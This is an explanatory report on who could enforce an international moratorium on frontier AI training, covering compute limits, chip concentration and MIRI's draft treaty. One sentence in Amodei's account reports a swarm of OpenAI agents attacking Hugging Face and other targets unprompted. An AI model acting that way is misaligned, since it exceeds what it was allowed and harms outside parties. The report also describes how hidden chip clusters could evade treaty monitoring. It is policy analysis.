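# Which governments would enforce an international moratorium on frontier AI training, and how few countries shape AI development

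## What a training moratorium would forbid and why it needs governments

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a binding ban on training AI models above a set limit, either until a fixed date or until developers and regulators have met stated conditions. An international moratorium would rest on an agreement between countries. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, e.g. the newest models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No such moratorium is in force. People have proposed versions since 2023, usually with more detail about what to ban than about who would enforce the ban. The choice of what to ban affects enforcement because it determines what a government's inspectors have to look for.

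### Training runs and training compute

A large AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make later predictions more accurate. A frontier run processes trillions of tokens on thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, and a training moratorium in the strict sense would not restrict it.

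Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on numbers with a fractional part. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

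Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the example training run in about two and a half weeks.

The formula is approximate. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters each token uses. The formula also leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and much of the reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success) that developers now add after pretraining. A law with a FLOP limit would have to specify which of these count toward the limit.

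### Measures that fall short of a training ban

Public debate often confuses a moratorium with weaker measures, such as a ban on release, which lets a developer train a model and keep it. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI*, describes the US government pulling Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. A model withdrawn in this way still exists, so thieves can copy it and its developer can go on using it in-house, including for research on its successor.

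A duty to test frontier models may not delay their release for long. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished its evaluation by a deadline. The institute's reviewers concluded that the duty would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models.

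Companies can also slow down voluntarily. Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. These delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but Anthropic set the terms itself and can change them.

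Limits on chips, such as US export controls, can keep a country from assembling enough of them for a frontier training run. But they do not stop a developer that already has enough chips from training, and they also restrict buyers who only want to use models.

Since the summer of 2026, much of the discussion has been about "pacing the frontier", a looser idea than a moratorium. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers, in a given country or worldwide, build AIs that exceed a chosen level of capability. On that definition, a moratorium would be one way of pacing, arguably the bluntest. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has done most to popularise the phrase, uses it more narrowly, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

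### The four tasks of enforcement

Enforcing a training moratorium requires someone to make the rule, find violations, stop a run that breaks the rule, and act against a country that refuses to cooperate. AI companies know the technology better than any ministry, and many of their leaders now want a slowdown, so it is reasonable to ask why they could not do this among themselves.

AI companies have trouble even making such a rule themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among American developers that progress may soon need slowing, and that no single lab can do it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. A company that pauses by itself mostly hands its lead to a competitor, possibly a less careful one.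 The companies would therefore need an agreement, but in the United States, competitors that agree to hold back products take a legal risk.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how a joint pause could violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing the justification. These include agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles. Even a court willing to weigh benefits and harms might not accept safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they needed a ban on competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public.

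The companies' antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are notified and pause work on similar models. Work resumes after the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, Felstead sees little antitrust risk but also little effect. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A pause would need commitments, notices, verification and penalties for defection to hold, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove an unlawful agreement. Plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and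 state attorneys general can sue even if federal agencies choose not to.

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal order to stop is not conspiring with anyone. An exemption for the companies is more contentious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but favours a narrow mechanism for safety. Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle with a single act, but the other three tasks would remain.

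Finding violations requires access to data centres, records and staff. A company can let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done with groups such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, but it has no right to inspect a rival. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. The technology critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. His objection seems right for a moratorium, because the main concern would be a company that never invited evaluators in.

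Stopping a training run is harder still for a private party. A cloud provider can cut off a customer if its contract allows this, but a developer that owns its data centre doesn't depend on a provider. A competitor could at most sue for breach of contract, and the run might well finish before the case did. A government can order the machines shut down and send officers to enforce the order, at least on its own territory. Against a country that stays outside the agreement (a holdout), governments can use diplomatic pressure, sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, force. Companies may have to carry out some of these measures, for example by halting chip shipments, but governments decide whether to use them against another country.

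### Who was to enforce the main proposals

The first call to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, but the letter does not specify which governments. It also sets no FLOP limit, and an inspector cannot easily tell during a training run whether the result will be "more powerful than GPT-4". More than 31,000 people signed. No lab paused, likely because, as Felstead writes, none could be confident the others would follow.

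Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture drafted a treaty under which member countries would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21 (Miotti, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). The 100-billion-parameter model in the example would use six times the higher limit. The draft goes well beyond a moratorium on training, because it prohibits possession and use as well as development, for both military and civilian purposes. Miotti treats compute as an imperfect stand-in for capability and expects the limits to need lowering as better algorithms achieve more with fewer operations, so the draft calls for a review at least once a year. Its definition of a FLOP as a 32-bit operation would need attention before anyone signed, because developers now do most large-scale training in shorter number formats, and on a literal reading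 much of that work might not count.

Under Miotti's draft, enforcement falls first to each member country. Each would report where its large concentrations of advanced chips are, accept checks on them, and rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run before or just after it crosses the limit. Members would negotiate in good faith to set up an international verification agency. They would also report suspected dangerous development to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries without frontier developers could bring it into force without binding anyone who trains frontier models. The draft sets no penalty for staying out, and members could leave on six months' notice.

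By 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved from calling for a six-month pause to calling for an open-ended prohibition with a narrower target. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how to determine whether either condition had been met. Not all signatories interpret it the same way. Hardin's release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, as saying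 that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement's brevity helped attract supporters ranging from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, but it left the legal design to others, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted an international agreement the same year.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, and that the number of signatories soon passed 1,300. The statement warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone. The only government it names is that of the United States,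 which it asks to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that the option exists. It proposes no limit, date or ban, and does not yet ask any government to enforce one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

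Amodei's own essay followed on 12 September. He says he changed his mind about speed because AI is playing a growing part in building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would prevent such agreements. Third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

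The other executives answered within days. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). White (2026), in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators and added that a handful of entities must not control the technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared, by Parekh's account. Altman made the firmest promise of these replies, but a company can admit evaluators without agreeing to slow anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning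 the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

Amodei has since asked for legislation. His outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators and a legal "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, for which he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would let a government delay frontier developers under its own law, but it would not be a moratorium. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

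## How few countries and companies build frontier models

The number of governments a moratorium would need depends on where companies train frontier models and who supplies the machines. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of five leading frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five are under American control, since Google owns the London-based Google DeepMind. In December 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million, because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

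Together the five used about 6 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. An inspector who watched only these companies would miss most of the chips that could train a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

Stanford HAI also counts notable models by country. Of the 95 released in 2025, US institutions contributed to 50, Chinese institutions to 30 and South Korean institutions to 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. A model with authors in two countries can count twice. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) produced 42 of the 95. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", because Epoch AI, which compiles the list by hand, includes models for their historical significance or citations as well as their capability.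 Other countries' share is even smaller when models are weighted by training compute. An August 2026 chart by Dror Poleg, which uses the same database, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all of that compute.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate each country's share of AI computing capacity, based on where the chips are located. As of October 2026, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries shared the remaining 18%.

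Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. That share is close to the 72% only by coincidence, since these five companies keep some of their chips abroad and other American companies own chips too. Google alone held about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any one of the five, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

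The Chinese figure is the least certain because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

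One of Grunewald's cases shows why the counts differ. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The chips in those servers count towards Southeast Asia by location, Singapore by ownership and China by use.

Within the United States, too, the company that uses a data centre may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. A government that wanted to stop a training run there could order either company to stop it.

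Most countries have almost no AI data centres. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps where cloud companies offer AI chips to the public. Accounts of the group's work put the number of host countries at 32 (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*), 33 (ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*) or 34 (a passage quoted by Deloitte). The passage Deloitte quotes adds that only 24 of the 34 have access to computing capacity suited to training. On any of these counts, more than 150 countries have almost no AI data centres. The maps cover only public cloud services, so they may miss clusters that a company or government keeps for itself.

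A foreign company may run the data centres a country hosts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment, and 56% among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its data centres. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%.

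The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its AI capacity, because a small server hall counts the same as a frontier training site. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but it also lists more in Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523) than in China (449).

A country trying to join the leaders would have to outspend companies whose budgets are growing fast. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing capacity for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A national cluster that seems large when a government announces it may therefore be a small part of total capacity by the time it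 opens.

### The chip supply chain

Frontier developers depend on a chain of suppliers in only a few countries. A supplier country is one that makes something essential for producing advanced AI chips.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | Nvidia accounts for over 60% of installed capacity |
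| Manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | One supplier |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three suppliers |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and coating machines | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan | Several suppliers, with Tokyo Electron dominant in coating machines |
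| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | A few suppliers |

A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry uses light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. Before each layer is printed, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. A packaging plant then mounts the logic chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

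Lithography and chip manufacturing each have a single dominant supplier. Nvidia's position in chip design is weaker because its largest customers also design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's in-house chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But a new designer still needs a foundry, and TSMC makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia's rivals as well as for Nvidia.

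A company's headquarters and its factories can be in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries take part in each. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one of those is produced or carried out in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are produced or carried out in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither having the companies nor having the production is enough by itself to give a government control. TSMC is becoming a larger example of this split, as it remains a Taiwanese company but began production at new plants in the United States in 2025.

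New chip suppliers are slow to appear. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity in 2026, because additional factories take years to build. New chips are easier to track as a result, since the list of factories changes little from year to year.

The United States and its allies do not control the whole chip supply chain. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China could therefore retaliate if other countries used the supply chain against it.

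### China's domestic chips

China has a company at most steps of the supply chain, usually well behind the leader. Huawei designs Ascend AI chips, the foundry SMIC makes them, and the memory maker CXMT has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips. Each Ascend chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million.

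Even that output relies on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts during 2026. After that, memory will be Huawei's main constraint. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep SMIC from getting EUV machines, so it has to print fine circuits in repeated passes with older machines. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

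However, a moratorium would still have to deal with China's computing capacity, because a small share of a very large total can be enough for a frontier training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 40% of its rated speed, Horinger would complete a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the example used earlier, in about two days, and could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The real pace would be slower because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, but even at a quarter of the speed assumed here, Horinger would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in Miotti's draft treaty in less than two days.

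Chinese developers are already trying to do without foreign chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. The chip shortage limits how many large training runs China can carry out at once, and how many customers it can serve, more than it limits whether China can do a large run at all.

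### "The Closing Window"

Concentration makes a moratorium easier to enforce, but it may not last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to use it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and uses the institute's 2025 draft agreement as the model. Under that agreement, governments would ban training above a compute limit and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermines the limit, and let other governments check all of this. Barnett does not call for such a ban now but argues for keeping the option open.

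Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the option of a moratorium, in four groups. Governments could lose track of the hardware. The compute limit could stop working because developers need less compute or learn to spread a training run over many small clusters. Someone could train or release a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that could cause mass harm or help build a model that could. Political obstacles could also arise, for example if the public came to depend on AI or more countries became important to an agreement.

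Barnett judges whether governments could reverse each of the fifteen. Four are reversible, and three of these are political: a refusal to accept inspections, a lack of deterrence, and the influence of AI companies. Five are almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical, e.g. better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. This is the strongest part of the paper because it identifies a drawback of waiting. Developers may learn to train models cheaply in the meantime, and they would keep that knowledge even if governments quickly changed their minds about inspections.

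The compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, an equally capable model would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after three years at the low rate, or three and a half months on 1,000 H100s. At the high rate, it would need about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or two weeks on a single H100. The high rate seems unlikely to hold for three years. But even at the low rate, clusters far too small for satellites to identify could, within a few years, train models as capable as today's frontier models. Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well as large training runs.

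A dangerous model would be much harder to control than the training run that produced it, because a small cluster can run it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival government.

The argument is weaker on timing. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, or how to recognise the point of no return, and recommends acting early for that reason. The same reasoning would have supported acting early in 2023 and would support it again in 2030, so a government cannot use it to decide when the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks. Barnett answers that the first steps are not very demanding. This is probably true of tracking chips and requiring companies to report on their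 models. Keeping the chip supply chain narrow, which Barnett also recommends, would be a greater burden on the countries outside it, because they would have to keep depending on a few foreign suppliers.

### How long the concentration will last

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than their share of the chips would suggest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American models "at least several months ahead" in May 2026. Anthropic has an interest in this assessment because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls on them. But the Stanford index, as reported by BestHub, also found a small gap, with Anthropic's best model leading its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7% in March 2026. That percentage can't be converted into months, but both figures suggest a short lead.

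Anthropic says Chinese developers are close behind because of talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. It believes the US lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the United States closed these routes. If the United States alone adopted a moratorium while its lead was only a few months, Chinese developers would soon catch up. Anthropic calls China the only other country with well-funded, highly talented developers pursuing the frontier, so the size of the lead affects how the two governments would bargain more than how many governments would have to agree.

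Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could quickly increase the number of countries building frontier models. A country that refused to join a moratorium could start from one and use its chips only to improve it, which may take far less computation than pretraining a new model. Among the notable models released in 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release, after API access, which lets customers use a model without holding a copy. But Anthropic notes that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. If that continues, the best open models will probably fall further behind the frontier, though nobody can recall the ones already released.

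Falling compute needs have not yet spread frontier development to more companies, because the leaders use the savings to build better models. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A handful of companies will therefore probably continue to build the most capable models, while more and more groups become able to reproduce the best model of two or three years before. If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, those groups will eventually matter as much to a moratorium as the leaders do.

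New data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere may spread hardware more than control over it. American companies run much of the foreign capacity in the dataset compiled by Richardson and colleagues, including in some Middle Eastern countries. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Cheap energy is also a smaller advantage than it seems. In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models trade in computing services among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Modest doubts about a country's regulation or reliability can cancel out the savings on electricity.

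Forecasts show little change in national shares of AI computing capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 15% of the world's capacity in 2031, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%. This leaves about 69% for the United States, close to its share today.

Barnett replies that absolute numbers matter more than shares, and that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Existing figures support this. If countries other than the United States and China held 18% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, they had about 3 million between them. The example run would need only 10,000 H100-equivalents in one place.

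## The case for enforcement led by the United States and China

The United States and China could stop most frontier training without acting outside their own territory, since about four-fifths of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in those two countries. Supporters of enforcement led by these two governments add that the two could jointly keep other countries from building what they had given up themselves. The most detailed version of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on historical precedents.

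### Why these two governments

Scher and colleagues' argument depends on how long a pause would last. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain other countries, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They think a halt may have to last decades, because nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A halt that long would have to cover every country, which they think a coalition led by the United States and China could achieve.

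Most of the coalition's pressure on other countries would be economic. In a November 2025 reply to critics, MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could bar imports of those countries' AI services. Because chips wear out and go out of date, a holdout's useful computing capacity would gradually shrink.

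Scher and colleagues also argue that a small leadership could update the rules faster as the technology changes, because fewer governments would have to approve each change. The United States and China worry most about each other, so the draft lets each check on the other directly instead of relying on an international staff. Co-author Abecassis compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. The two governments would not need to trust each other, but both would need to see superintelligence as a threat on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

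### The limits on training

Under the draft, a developer needs no permission for a training run below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government has to report the run in advance and give the agreement's technical staff access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical staff can examine the model during training and order a pause if they see worrying capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, members would ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

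A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training done after pretraining, and is aimed at models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with open weights. Governments can't stop people from running copies they have already downloaded, but inspectors can look for the chip clusters needed to make large modifications.

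The draft also covers training in short number formats, which the definition of a FLOP in Miotti's treaty might exclude. Scher and colleagues count each operation as one, whatever its format, or convert the total to 16-bit operations if that gives a higher number.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the moratorium once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. They leave the exact conditions open, so members would have to settle them later.

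### Why sixteen chips

Developers could evade limits on training by using unmonitored chips, so members would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, although some would have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

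The choice of 16 rests partly on how long a hidden cluster would take to break the training ban. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in 16-bit training. For sixteen of them:

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume the developer uses an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's rated speed, and achieves 50% of that speed. The table applies both sets of assumptions to all three limits.

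| Limit | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report and approval | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The margin looks adequate for training a new model. Few groups would run a secret project for two to five years to get a model trained with less compute than several that anyone can already download. The post-training ban is much easier to break. A group with an unregistered cluster of legal size could post-train a strong open model past the 10^23 limit in ten weeks to six months.

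A group could also link several small clusters. Ten sets of 16 chips would cost about $5 million and cut the five years to six months. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips networked to work together as a single cluster, but someone would have to detect it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft's timetable points to the same difficulty. One article gives members 120 days to register all their clusters and move them into declared facilities, but an appendix allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips.

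Better algorithms would shorten all these training times. Even at the low end of the range that Barnett cites, three years of algorithmic progress could let sixteen chips train a model that matches today's 10^24-FLOP model in just over two months instead of five years. The cluster limit therefore depends on restricting research as well.

### Control of chips and research

Members would track new AI chips from the factory to a registered data centre. They would normally approve sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Chipmaking machines can add to a country's computing capacity for many years, so even a sale between members would need approval from both the United States and China. The two governments could also cap yearly chip production to keep any country from stockpiling chips for a breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking the agreement to get ahead.

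Denying chips to outsiders takes more than two governments, and MIRI lists Taiwan and the Netherlands, the homes of TSMC and ASML, as key participants alongside the United States and China. Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward for Taiwan to sign a treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. China would have to accept a similar arrangement for the factories that make most of the world's leading AI chips, which seems much harder.

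Members would also ban or supervise research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient AI chips and methods of spreading a training run over many sites. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish banned research, though work on narrow applications such as drug discovery would stay legal. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

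The draft's restrictions on research may be the hardest part for a democracy to accept, because publishing a scientific paper could become an offence. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a single invention can undo a limit on compute. They cite one estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about 7-fold. That was roughly two years of ordinary progress at once, and inspectors might get little warning of a similar advance.

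### From inspection to force

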